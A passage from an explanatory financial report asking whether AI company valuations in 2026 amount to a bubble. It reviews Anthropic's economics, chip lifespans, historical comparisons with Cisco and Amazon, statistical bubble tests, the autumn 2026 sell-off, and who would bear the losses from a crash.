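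### Falling costs and automated research

Defenders of the valuations have two further replies, both based on how fast AI is improving. The first is that better chips and more efficient models keep lowering the cost of a given task. This helps a developer's margin only if its prices fall more slowly than its costs. If both halve, the margin stays the same, and customers must buy twice as much to keep revenue from falling. Between early 2025 and the middle of 2026, Anthropic's costs clearly fell faster than its revenue per unit of computing. Anthropic can't count on that continuing, because rivals benefit from the same chips and often learn the same methods within months.

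The second reply is that AI will soon do much of the research on AI. Anthropic expects its models to be able to "dramatically" accelerate AI development, according to Deutscher, and Mowshowitz reads this as the core of its business plan. A developer with a slightly better model could use it to build the next one sooner, so its lead would grow. That would be the strongest answer to Baker, because cheap models would fall further behind and the developer might earn far more than $156 billion a year.

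Automated research might also help several developers at once. If they reach it within a few months of each other, each must spend heavily on it and none gains much of a lead. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself claims in its sales document that its business will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve automated research. This suggests that the company's $1.5 trillion price includes a large bet on one technical result. Investors who accept the bet should use the table row that allows for failure, and look for growth nearer 34% than 25%.

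### How long chips stay useful

The profit margin also depends on how long AI chips last. A $100 chip that earns money for five years costs $20 a year, and one that earns money for two and a half years costs $40. If chips that last five years cost a developer 25 cents per dollar of revenue, chips that last half as long would cost 50 cents, eliminating a 25% margin. Developers that rent chips are also affected, because the owners will charge more in the next contract.

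The economist Servaas Storm warns in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking that AI chips and servers risk becoming economically obsolete within two or three years. The old chips would still work, but newer ones would do the same job with so much less electricity that customers would no longer pay enough to cover the cost of running the old ones.

Large technology companies usually assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. Later that year, CoreWeave said a customer had renewed its contract for a large group of Nvidia H100 chips, a model first sold in 2022, at a price within 5% of the original.

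The CoreWeave renewal and Anthropic's $5 billion of short-notice computing are evidence against Storm's estimate that chips last only two or three years. But both date from a shortage, when desperate buyers will rent old chips. If supply caught up with demand, customers would give up the oldest and least efficient chips first, and Storm's estimate might then look reasonable. Longer chip lives therefore depend heavily on high demand, so the two are not separate reasons for optimism about profits.

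### Cisco and Amazon

Investors in 2000 also paid share prices that only years of rapid growth could justify. Cisco, which sold the equipment that ran the internet, was very profitable. Amazon was losing money, and many people doubted it would survive. The table shows the same backwards valuation for both companies, assuming a return of 10% a year and a final valuation of 25 times earnings.

| | Cisco, from its March 2000 peak | Amazon, from its December 1999 peak |
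|---|---|---|
| Valuation | about $550 billion | about $37 billion |
| Yearly revenue at the start | $18.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Yearly revenue ten years later | $40.0 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Average growth in revenue | 8% a year | 31% a year |
| Profit needed after ten years | $57 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Actual profit after ten years | $7.8 billion | $0.9 billion |

Cisco's growth before its share price peaked in 2000 was a very poor guide to its next ten years. Its revenue grew by more than 50% in the year to July 2000, but two years later it was back at its 2000 level because telecom and internet companies had stopped buying. Cisco lost about $1 billion in its 2001 fiscal year, then returned to profit the next year and kept its lead in its market. Yet ten years after the peak, it still earned less than a seventh of the profit needed to justify its peak share price.

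Amazon is the more interesting case for Anthropic, because it did grow fast enough. Its revenue rose fifteen-fold in a decade, which is more than Anthropic needs. But Amazon kept less than 4 cents of each dollar as profit, and it had issued many new shares along the way. Someone who bought at the December 1999 peak earned only about 2% a year over the following ten years. (People who held on for another ten did extremely well.)

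Amazon later came close to the growth Anthropic needs from a similar starting size. Its revenue went from $74 billion in 2013 to $575 billion in 2023, or about 23% a year, so growth on this scale is possible. Its profit in 2023 was $30 billion, a fifth of what Anthropic's price requires. Retailers have thin margins, and an AI developer's may well be higher. But investors who bought Amazon at the end of 2013 could do well on that profit because they had paid less than three times its yearly revenue. Anthropic's IPO price was about 22 times its annualized revenue, almost exactly Amazon's multiple at its 1999 peak.

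## What price tests and the 2026 sell-off show

Some economists look for bubbles in the way prices move, which doesn't require a forecast of profits. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the most widely used of these tests in 2015. It tests for explosive prices, which grow faster than a random walk allows. In a random walk, the next change doesn't depend on how high the price has already climbed.

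A bubble should make prices explosive because the unsupported part of the price has to grow faster than the rest. In the earlier example, $50 of unsupported value had to grow by 37.5% a year while it survived. If the share also has $100 of fundamental value growing at 5% a year, the whole price rises by 16% in the first year, 18% in the second, 20% in the third and 22% in the fourth.

### How the test works

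The test uses one equation, shown here without some technical terms:

pₜ − pₜ₋₁ = a + b × pₜ₋₁ + random error

Here p is the logarithm of the price, or the ratio of the price to dividends. If b is zero, the price follows a random walk. If b is above zero, rises get larger as the price gets higher. With a monthly b of 0.05, a price-dividend ratio that is 10 points above its normal level gains half a point in the next month on average, and one that is 40 points above gains 2 points. The procedure has five steps:

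1. Choose a month, such as March 2000, and estimate b from all the prices up to then.
2. Estimate b again from later and later starting dates, stopping when too few months are left. With ten years of monthly prices, the usual minimum is 21 months.
3. Divide each estimate by its margin of error and keep the largest result.
4. Do the same with thousands of simulated random walks. If the real result is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, call the month explosive.
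5. Move forward a month and repeat.

The test dates a bubble from the first explosive month until the result drops back below the threshold. It uses many starting dates because it could otherwise miss a short boom if the data also include years of calm prices, or a new boom if they include an earlier boom and crash.

### False alarms from new technology

The threshold in step 4 should limit false signals to about 5%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show that the true rate can be close to 100% when a new technology is spreading through the economy. In their model, the technology adds a temporary boost to dividend growth, which rises to a peak and then fades. If δ is the boost in each year, it raises the logarithm of the share's fundamental value by:

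Tₜ = δₜ₊₁ + ρδₜ₊₂ + ρ²δₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor ρ is about 0.97 a year for American shares. Suppose investors learn that a technology will one day raise dividends by 50% in a single step. Ten years before the step, the share should cost about 36% more than it would without the technology. Five years before, it should cost 43% more, and in the last year 50% more. Until dividends rise, this premium, T, grows by about 3% a year, the same rate at which a bubble would have to grow in the model, so prices alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

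Chen and colleagues simulated share prices with a technology boost but no bubble, using figures typical of American shares since the Second World War. They then ran the standard bubble test, which wrongly detected a bubble in 93% of the samples for prices with the normal trend removed, and in 100% for price-dividend ratios.

To address this, they test only the part of the price that technology does not explain. They measure technology by productivity, investment in information technology and the number of patents granted. They estimate how prices moved with these measures before the boom, use that relationship to predict prices during the boom, and run the test on the difference between actual and predicted prices.

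For the Nasdaq of the 1990s, the standard test detects explosive prices in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. The adjusted test detects them only from December 1999 to March 2000. For the AI boom of 2020 to 2025, the adjusted test gives no signal for the market index, and that result holds under 121 alternative choices of the earlier period used for the estimates. When Chen and colleagues test Tesla and Apple separately, they still find signs of explosive prices.

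The result for the 1990s is more convincing than the one for AI, because a boom can inflate the technology measures. Suppose shares are 40% too expensive, and companies use the high prices to raise money for data centers. If the extra investment raises the model's predicted prices by 30%, shares will look only about 8% too expensive (1.40 ÷ 1.30 = 1.08). A signal that survives this adjustment, as in 1999 and 2000, is therefore strong evidence of a bubble, while the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, especially in a boom where share sales pay for so much computing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also report that the relationship between technology and prices was not stable in either period. Their data end in 2025, so they can't show whether prices became explosive before the peak of October 2026.

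*General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2026) presents a model in which the arrival of a technology as widely useful as electricity or AI makes share bubbles inevitable, even though investors expect that they may collapse. If the model is right, technology and bubbles are not rival explanations, and a price test that removes everything that moves with technology could also remove part of the bubble.

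### Tests of individual companies

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, address a different weakness. Standard tests work best when the size of price swings is fairly steady, but AI shares go through long periods of large swings, which can look like the start of a bubble. Their test allows for this. It also uses separate thresholds for the start and end of a bubble, because a price that has just been explosive no longer behaves like the random walk used to set the starting threshold. They examined ten years of daily prices for twelve companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet, Tesla and the chip manufacturer TSMC, and focused on 2020 to 2025.

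In price tests, many of these companies showed explosive prices, but at different times. Tesla's episode ran from June 2020 to March 2021 and Nvidia's from January to August 2024. Alphabet and TSMC showed particularly strong signs of explosive pricing in the latest part of the boom.

A bubble in this sense need not end in a crash. Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, three months after the supposed collapse. Even when a crash does follow, prices may stay above their level at the start of the bubble. Sarkar and Wells date the Nasdaq bubble from April 1995, when the index stood at around 840. At the bottom of the crash in October 2002 it was 1,114, so someone who bought on the first signal and held on was still about a third ahead. The test identifies unusually fast growth in the price but does not compare the price with profits.

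Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that no single test can settle the question. They propose combining price tests with estimates of fundamental value, measures of investor mood and share issuance, and calculations of how long data centers take to pay for themselves. They would apply these methods separately to chips, cloud computing, model developers and other parts of the industry. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas, including highly valued private developers, applications with thin profits and speculative data-center projects. They think revenue and high profit margins support much of the value of the largest listed suppliers.

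| Work | Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | US share prices in the 1990s and from 2020 to 2025, with three measures of technology | Standard test after removing the estimated effect of technology | Explosive from December 1999 to March 2000, no signal for the index from 2020 to 2025 |
| Sarkar and Wells | Daily prices of twelve companies over ten years | Test that allows for changing volatility | Explosive episodes at different times, including Nvidia in 2024 |
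| Wang and Chen | Published research and industry figures up to May 2026 | Review of several kinds of evidence | Bubbles in some parts of the industry |

These results conflict less than they seem to. An index can grow at a reasonable pace while a few of its companies soar, and Sarkar and Wells don't remove the effect of technology. Nvidia's rapid rise in 2024 may have reflected its rapidly growing profits. Wang and Chen's view of the private developers is the most relevant to Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is their reading of the evidence, not a statistical test, and it predates Anthropic's published accounts.

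### A bubble index from The Economist's archive

Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge used large language models to analyze about 796,000 articles from The Economist, some 468,000 of which discussed financial markets in substance (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). The models scored these articles for signs of a bubble, such as speculative stories about the future, and the economists turned the scores into an index.

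The articles date from 1843 to 2013. The economists compared the index with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, from the railway mania of the 1840s to the housing boom before 2008 (Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026)). They then extended the index to September 2026. One statistical model estimated a 97% chance that AI shares were in a bubble that month, and two others estimated about 40%.

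The 97% comes from a dynamic factor model, which estimates one hidden condition from the way many measures move together. Wilkins reports that the three models weight the article scores differently. The weights can matter a great deal, because the result depends on how common alarming articles are, under each model, when there is no bubble. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 months fall in bubbles, and journalists sound very alarmed in 50 of those 100. If they sound just as alarmed in 1% of the other 900 months, there are 9 false alarms, and a month of such coverage has an 85% chance of falling in a bubble. If the rate is 8%, there are 72 false alarms and the chance is only 41%.

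News reports differ on what the index showed in 2000. Wilkins gives the dot-com probability as 94%. *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives 92% for the dynamic factor model at the dot-com peak. According to Techkoll, 94% is the percentage of comparisons in which the index was higher during the dot-com bubble than in a normal month, so Wilkins probably mistook it for a probability.

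For all the bubbles together, the index was higher in the bubble month than in the normal month in 74% of comparisons. Random guessing would give 50%, so the index helps to tell the two apart but is often wrong. It also reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11%, according to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). These results show that the index is useful, but they fall far short of the near certainty that a 97% bubble probability suggests.

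Journalists also give many false alarms. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time. The economists therefore check whether warnings are stronger than usual. Sputnik also reports that a crash followed every time the index rose above 40% to 50%. But at a rate of 5.7% per half-year, 170 years would contain only about 20 crashes, so that pattern must rest on few cases.

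London Business School overstated the results in the headline of its announcement, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026). The Intellectualist's *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (2026) points out that none of the three figures is the chance of an imminent crash, and Techkoll reports that the researchers separate identifying a bubble from predicting when it will burst. The 22 historical bubbles were also identified in hindsight, usually because prices had collapsed. The index mainly measures how closely recent financial writing resembles the writing that came before those collapses. It does not measure how far prices exceed fundamental value.

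### How often booms end in crashes

Another approach is to collect every steep rise in prices, including those that ended well, and count how many were followed by a crash. This avoids the hindsight that Eugene Fama objected to. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You did this for American industries in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They found 40 cases since the 1920s in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then fell by 40% or more within two years.

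The chance of a crash increased with the size of the rise, from about 20% when an industry had beaten the market by 50 points to 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150 points. But the industries' average returns after a rise of 100 points were not unusually low, because the ones that didn't crash often kept rising. Even in the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices first rose by another 30% on average.

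Whole countries' stock markets crash much less often after a boom. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, found that markets whose inflation-adjusted prices doubled in a year had a 6.9% chance of halving in the next year and a 17.2% chance of doing so at some point in the next five. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, extended the study of American industries to 2024 and repeated it with separate data from 1871 to 1938. They conclude that booms predict larger swings in both directions but do not reliably predict crashes.

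The risk of a crash is highest for individual companies. In a 2025 working paper, Greenwood and Christian Stolborg studied 5,306 cases in which a company's shares doubled in a year, became very expensive compared with its sales or net worth, and then fell by at least half within two years. Because they selected only rises that ended in a crash, they also needed the rises that didn't to estimate how often a crash follows. According to Powell (2026), in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger*, the chance of a crash was about 67%, and it rose to 75% when analysts' forecasts of long-term profit growth were one standard deviation higher.

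| What rose | Size of the rise | Size of the crash | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's stock market | Doubled in one year, after inflation | At least 50% | 6.9% in one year, 17.2% in five |
| An American industry | Doubled in two years and beat the market by 100 points | At least 40% | 53% in two years |
| One company's shares | Doubled in one year and became very expensive | At least 50% | 67% in two years |

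Part of the difference is that single companies' share prices swing more than whole markets. The results for companies are still relevant to AI, where analysts' profit forecasts reached record highs in 2026. When the shares in Greenwood and Stolborg's study peaked, only 7% of analysts' forecasts were for a fall, and short sellers had bet against 5% of the shares, less than at the average company. Crashes were also more likely when fees for borrowing shares were high, which supports the earlier argument that optimists set prices when pessimists can't easily sell short.

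Fewer than 10% of articles about these companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and the percentage didn't rise after the crash began, so it is little guide to when a crash will come. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support Powell's conclusion that warnings of a bubble are reassuring and that the danger is greater when they stop. The finding also differs from the Economist study's claim that unusually loud warnings come before crashes, perhaps because journalists worry about a whole market more readily than they criticize one popular company.

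### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite reached a record in October 2026. On November 5 it fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below the record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). After another fall on December 4, it stood at 24,187, only about 0.5% below its November 5 level.

Chip companies fell much further. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20. They were still about 48% below their peak a week later, according to 中财网, and fell another 7.8% on December 4.

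The fall in chip shares was not yet a crash by the definition Greenwood, Shleifer and You use for industries. Nvidia's shares had fallen by close to the 50% that Greenwood and Stolborg require for a crash in a single company.

The Nasdaq fell much faster in 2000 than in 2026, losing about a third of its value in the two months after its March peak. But the leading equipment supplier fell faster in 2026. Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value in just over six weeks, while Cisco's took until about December 2000 to lose half. Nvidia's shares were far cheaper relative to its profits than Cisco's had been, so investors were probably less worried about that ratio than about whether the profits would last.

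A fall of 12% in the Nasdaq is not unusual, and much larger ones have had very different endings:

| Fall in the Nasdaq Composite | Size | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 1998 | 30% | The index more than tripled by March 2000 |
| March 2000 to October 2002 | 78% | It took until 2015 to pass its old record |
| November 2021 to December 2022 | 36% | It passed its old record in early 2024 |
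| December 2024 to April 2025 | 24% | It passed its old record in June 2025 |

The 1998 fall did not end the tech bubble, which grew for another 17 months. Nvidia's shares have also fallen further than they did in the 2026 sell-off. They lost about two thirds of their value between November 2021 and October 2022, then rose to many times their old peak.

A fall in price can't prove that the earlier price was too high, because bad news also lowers fundamental value. Under the steady-growth formula, with a required return of 10% and growth of 5%, a rise of only 0.7 percentage points in the required return lowers a share's value by 12%. Explaining Nvidia's fall this way would take a rise of 4.5 points, which is implausible in six weeks. Investors would instead have to expect much lower profits, for example because they now believed that spending on data centers would soon drop.

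Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-center construction. OpenAI's reported failure to meet its revenue targets was also bad news for its suppliers' future sales. Given this news, a change in expected profits is an easier explanation for the 2026 fall than for the collapse of March 2000, which had no obvious trigger. But bad news can also frighten people who bought only to resell, and the price data would look the same. In Pástor and Veronesi's models, prices can also crash when nobody has overpaid.

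Stable prices wouldn't prove that shares were fairly valued either. Palm's mispricing lasted more than two months after newspapers explained it. Better evidence will come from whether AI companies earn the profits that investors were paying for in October, but that will take years.

### Developers with little price history

All these price tests need a long series of market prices, which the main AI developers don't have. By December 4, Anthropic's shares had traded for 11 days. SpaceX had been listed for about six months, and OpenAI was still private.

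Prices from private funding rounds are a poor substitute because there are few of them and companies choose when to raise money. A round that fails to attract enough investors may leave no price. A chart of OpenAI's completed rounds, for example, would omit September 2026, when too few investors would pay the price OpenAI wanted. The chart would therefore rise more smoothly than investors' opinion of the company.

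Alphabet, which owns Google, has the longest useful share-price record of any frontier developer, having been listed since 2004. Sarkar and Wells found some of the strongest signs of explosive prices in its shares. But Alphabet has large profits and still gets most of its revenue from advertising, so that result can't show whether investors overvalue a company like Anthropic, which has to earn almost everything from AI.

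## Who would bear the losses if prices fell?

How a company raises money affects who loses when its share price falls, and whether those people can absorb the loss or must pass it on to others. It has much less to do with whether the shares are too expensive. Internet companies in 1999 raised most of their money by selling shares, and their share prices still collapsed. People who call the AI boom "equity-financed" often mean both that it isn't a bubble and that its end would do little damage, but the way it is funded is mainly relevant to the second claim.

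A fall in share prices does not destroy anything by itself. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, from $120 to $24, almost $1.8 trillion of market value would disappear on the fully diluted count, but investors paid far less than that for the shares. People who bought at the $83 IPO price would lose 71% of their money. Investors in the May funding round, who paid roughly $53 a share, would lose about 55%. Those who invested in 2023 would still have large gains, and many employees would lose wealth they had never held as cash. The wider economy would suffer if shareholders then spent less or borrowers defaulted. It would also have lost the labor and materials used to build any data centers that nobody needs.

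### Bubbles with and without borrowed money

In *Leveraged bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) compared recessions in 17 rich countries between 1870 and 2013. They counted a bubble when the inflation-adjusted price of shares or houses rose more than one standard deviation above the country's trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. The second condition leaves out booms that later profits justified. American shares from 1998 to 2000 and American houses from 2005 to 2007 both meet the definition.

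They then separated bubbles by whether bank lending had grown faster or slower than its historical average before the recession. The table shows how much lower GDP per person was, five years after the recession began, than it would have been without the bubble. The estimates allow for differences in inflation, interest rates and several other conditions.

| Bubble before the recession | Extra loss, 1870–2013 | Extra loss, 1948–2013 |
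|---|---|---|
| Shares, slow credit growth | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Shares, fast credit growth | 3.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Housing, slow credit growth | 4.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Housing, fast credit growth | 8.5 points | 7.5 points |

Five years after a recession with no bubble, GDP per person was typically about 7% above its old peak, but after a housing bubble with fast credit growth it was still below the peak. The two post-war figures for shares are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Bubbles made little difference in the first year of a recession, so most of the harm came from a slow recovery.

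Financial crises have also been more common after housing bubbles. Since the Second World War, 7 of the 37 recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone came with a financial crisis, compared with 14 of the 25 that followed a housing bubble. In 11 of those 14, shares had been in a bubble too.

This is good evidence that a fall in AI shares alone would be much less harmful than the housing crash. But the average includes some terrible cases, such as the American share bubble of 1927 to 1929, which came before the Great Depression. The study also measures only bank lending, while AI companies have borrowed mostly through bonds and private credit. An AI crash could therefore count as a "slow credit" case in these data and still involve a lot of debt. However, the industry's debt of nearly $1.1 trillion is far smaller than the $7 trillion that American households added before 2007, when the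 economy was less than half its present size.

In *Asset Price Bubbles and Systemic Risk*, Brunnermeier, Rother and Schnabel (2019) used the price test of Phillips, Shi and Yu to find bubbles in 17 countries, and followed 1,264 financial institutions from 1987 to 2015. For each institution, they estimated how much larger the financial system's worst losses become when that institution is in trouble. This risk rose as bubbles grew and rose further when they burst. In a typical real-estate bust, the increase at the most vulnerable banks equaled almost 70% of the normal level. Size mattered most, but rapid loan growth and heavy use of short-term funding also increased the risk a bank posed to the system.

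Stock-market bubbles raised the risk by less, though Brunnermeier and colleagues warn against ignoring them. Their results suggest that large banks lending to data-center companies and private credit funds are worth watching, even if the developers themselves owe little.

### The case for a useful bubble

Some people think a bubble in AI shares could be good for everyone except the investors. In October 2025 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called AI an "industrial bubble", unlike banking bubbles such as the one that ended in 2008. He compared it to biotechnology in the 1990s, when many companies failed but some of their drugs saved lives.

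The economist Carlota Perez gave the idea a fuller form in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She describes five revolutions since the 1770s, including railways, electricity and computing. In each, financiers became overexcited and paid for far more new infrastructure than its early users needed. A crash followed, and later businesses spread the technology through the economy using what the investors had built. On this view, ordinary caution would have produced too few railways, because the people who build a network collect only part of its benefits. (Perez regards AI as a late stage of the computing revolution, so her pattern may not apply to it directly.)

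The fiber-optic networks of the 1990s fit this argument well, because cable that nobody needed in 2002 was still useful ten years later. AI chips lose their usefulness sooner. Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of a large campus, and after four to six years only the building and its power supply are still useful. If a glut of chips appeared in 2027 and demand took five years to catch up, most of those chips would be nearly worthless by then.

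Trained models would survive a crash in AI, although better ones would soon replace them, and what researchers have learned would help later developers. Bankrupt companies' chips would also sell cheaply, giving surviving developers and universities a few years of inexpensive computing. The argument that bubbles leave something useful behind is therefore weaker for data centers than it was for fiber, and stronger for research. It also requires comparing these benefits with what the same money and engineers would otherwise have produced, which its supporters seldom do.

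Shareholders could lose money even if AI works extremely well. In *AI and the stock market*, Lamont compares Cisco with the video-rental chain Blockbuster. Cisco was overpriced in 1999 but benefited from the internet. Blockbuster still had more than 9,000 stores in 2004, before the internet destroyed its business. Much of the gain went to Netflix, which was private in 1999, so stock market investors had no share in its early success. In Lamont's worst case, investors decide that most of today's listed companies resemble Blockbuster. Customers would then get better and cheaper services, but pension savers would lose money, and the losses would reach far beyond technology companies.

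### From share prices to spending

American households have more to lose from a crash than they did in 2000. Shares make up 21% of their wealth, about a quarter more than at the height of the dot-com boom, according to an Economist article reprinted in the Bunbury Herald. Households also save less than they did before the pandemic, so they would find it harder to absorb a loss without spending less. In mid-2025 they owned about $51 trillion of shares and mutual funds, according to Econbrowser's *What If?* *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports, from Federal Reserve data, that their shareholdings rose by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026.

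When people lose wealth they spend less. Economists call this the wealth effect and usually express it as cents of yearly spending per dollar of wealth. Suppose households own $60 trillion of shares and prices fall by 30%, a loss of $18 trillion. If households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, consumption falls by $540 billion a year, or about 1.6% of GDP. That is about 2.5% of consumer spending, roughly as much as spending grew in the year to September 2026.

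The result depends heavily on the 3-cent estimate. Bloomberg cites a 2020 study by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi that found this figure, and Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, calls it the conventional estimate. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, uses 2 cents in a briefing on AI. Ma (2025) reports an estimate of 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. The Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks the effect has been only about 1 cent since the pandemic.

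| Spending cut per dollar lost | Who uses or reports it | Fall in yearly spending | As a percentage of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | Furman | $180 billion | 0.5% |
| 2 cents | Bivens | $360 billion | 1.1% |
| 3 cents | Baker | $540 billion | 1.6% |
| 5 cents | Ma | $900 billion | 2.7% |

Baker's example gives a larger loss at 3 cents, $720 billion, because it applies a 30% fall to all US shares, including those that foreigners own. He thinks a loss of that size, together with a collapse in AI investment, would almost certainly cause a recession.

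Furman objects that consumption is not especially high compared with GDP, although share wealth has grown enormously in five years. If households had gained $30 trillion and spent 3 cents of each dollar, consumption would be $900 billion a year higher, which should be visible in the data. If they didn't spend the gains, they have less reason to cut back when the gains disappear. Baker replies that the extra spending may be hidden in housing. The cost of buying a home has risen about 20% more than rents since the pandemic, and the national accounts don't count a home purchase as consumption. He admits that this is speculative.

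A crash could be worse than the table suggests, though, if house prices fell too. Baker expects they would, because falling AI shares would leave fewer buyers for expensive houses and lead some owners to sell. In Jordà and colleagues' data, recessions that followed bubbles in both shares and housing were the most likely to involve a financial crisis.

Other recent work points to a larger effect than Furman's. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, find that spending has become more sensitive to share prices over time. They project historically large declines in consumption if the S&P 500 fell by 25%, 35% or 50%. Economists at the Banque de France attribute about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising share prices, assuming that each extra dollar of stock wealth raises spending by 2.7 cents, according to Econbrowser's *An AI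 Boom Reversal* (2026). A figure between 2 and 3 cents seems most reasonable, but Furman's point is a good reason not to be confident in it.

Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, made the best-known estimate of the losses from a crash as large as the dot-com one. She calculated that American households would lose more than $20 trillion, about 70% of the country's 2024 GDP, according to India Weekly. A summary of her interview with The Indicator from Planet Money (2025), an NPR podcast, gives a further $15 trillion of losses in the rest of the world and a fall of 3.5 percentage points in American consumption growth, enough to stop economic growth. Her numbers imply that households would cut spending by nearly 4 cents per dollar of lost wealth, toward the high end of the range. She also warned that the US government could do less to help than in 2001,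 because its debt is now about 120% of GDP and its borrowing costs are high.

The losses in the autumn of 2026 were far smaller. In mid-November, the S&P 500 was about 5% below its high, according to Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026). An Econbrowser scenario had the stock market losing about $3 trillion in value by the end of the year. If consumption fell by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, it would drop by about $80 billion, which would slow the economy but not shrink it.

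Wealthy people would take most of the direct losses, since the richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the shares. The newsletter econjared, by the economist Jared Bernstein, cites estimates that spending after inflation has boomed among the richest consumers but stayed flat for most. If rich households canceled holidays and home renovations, hotel staff and builders would lose work even if they owned no shares.

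### If data-center construction slows

AI investment adds less to American growth than the amounts spent suggest, because the country imports much of the equipment. If a cloud company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but so do imports, which are subtracted from GDP, so neither making nor canceling the purchase would change American GDP. Econbrowser finds that imports of computers and chips offset a large part of the investment boom. Manufacturers in Asia would therefore bear much of the loss if orders stopped. Local workers build the data centers, but including construction does not change Econbrowser's overall result.

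Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, estimates that AI investment and the wealth effect together add a bit under 1 percentage point to GDP growth, and thinks the wealth effect is probably the larger part. A fall in share prices could therefore do more harm by reducing consumer spending than by causing building projects to be canceled.

If share prices fall, AI investment will probably fall too, though not necessarily at the same time. Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reports that Capital Economics expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, which would drag on GDP. The firm forecasts that the S&P 500 will end 2027 about 17% below its October 2026 peak. A decline that gradual would give households and lenders time to adjust.

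### Developers with cash and developers without it

A crash hurts a developer mainly when the company next needs to raise money. Amazon sold nearly $700 million of convertible bonds in February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, which helped it survive until it became profitable. The online grocer Webvan had ordered $1 billion of automated warehouses in 1999 and needed investors to keep funding its expansion. It could not raise enough after the crash and went bankrupt in July 2001.

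Anthropic is in the stronger position today. It has large cash reserves and is close to breaking even, so it could go for years without selling shares if its revenue kept growing. The danger is its computing commitments, which rise to an average of about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its current pace of $68 billion a year, it would fall almost $50 billion a year short of those payments, even without counting staff costs.

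OpenAI depends much more on investors. The $11 billion it had raised in its unfinished round would cover about one quarter's adjusted operating loss, though it presumably still has some of the $122 billion it raised in March. At its current valuation, OpenAI could cover a year of such losses by selling about 3% of the company. If the valuation fell by 80%, it would have to sell 15%, and a second year of losses would dilute existing shareholders by a similar amount. Investors might also refuse to buy at any price that OpenAI would accept.

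A developer in that position would have to cut its research, raise its prices or renegotiate its computing contracts. Renegotiating would pass some of the loss to cloud companies and their lenders. A large cloud company might prefer to rescue the developer, since it would otherwise have to find new customers during a slump. Google could keep funding AI research from its advertising revenue, so a crash would probably leave fewer developers and make the richest technology companies more powerful. Customers could switch to the surviving developers fairly easily, but they might pay more once investors stopped subsidizing prices.

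### How much AI progress would slow

A crash would probably delay AI progress rather than stop it, because developers now have enough revenue to pay for a lot of computing. A gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year under a long contract. A developer that could spend only $50 billion a year from its own revenue would still have 3 to 5 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2025.

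Progress would still slow, because developers have relied on rapid growth in computing. If a developer planned to double its computing budget every year and a crash froze the budget for two years, it would reach each later budget two years late. Its models would fall less than two years behind schedule, because researchers would keep finding more efficient methods and a glut would make each dollar buy more computing. A delay of a year or so therefore seems plausible after a deep crash. It could be longer if investors stayed away for many years, as telecom investors did after 2000, or if the crash happened because the models had stopped improving.

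AI safety work could lose a larger share of its funding than AI development. Many of its donors hold shares in AI companies, and their other investments would probably fall at the same time. After a crash, politicians might also decide that AI had been overhyped and that rules for it could wait. Slower development would give researchers more time to deal with the risks, but they could have less money and political support.
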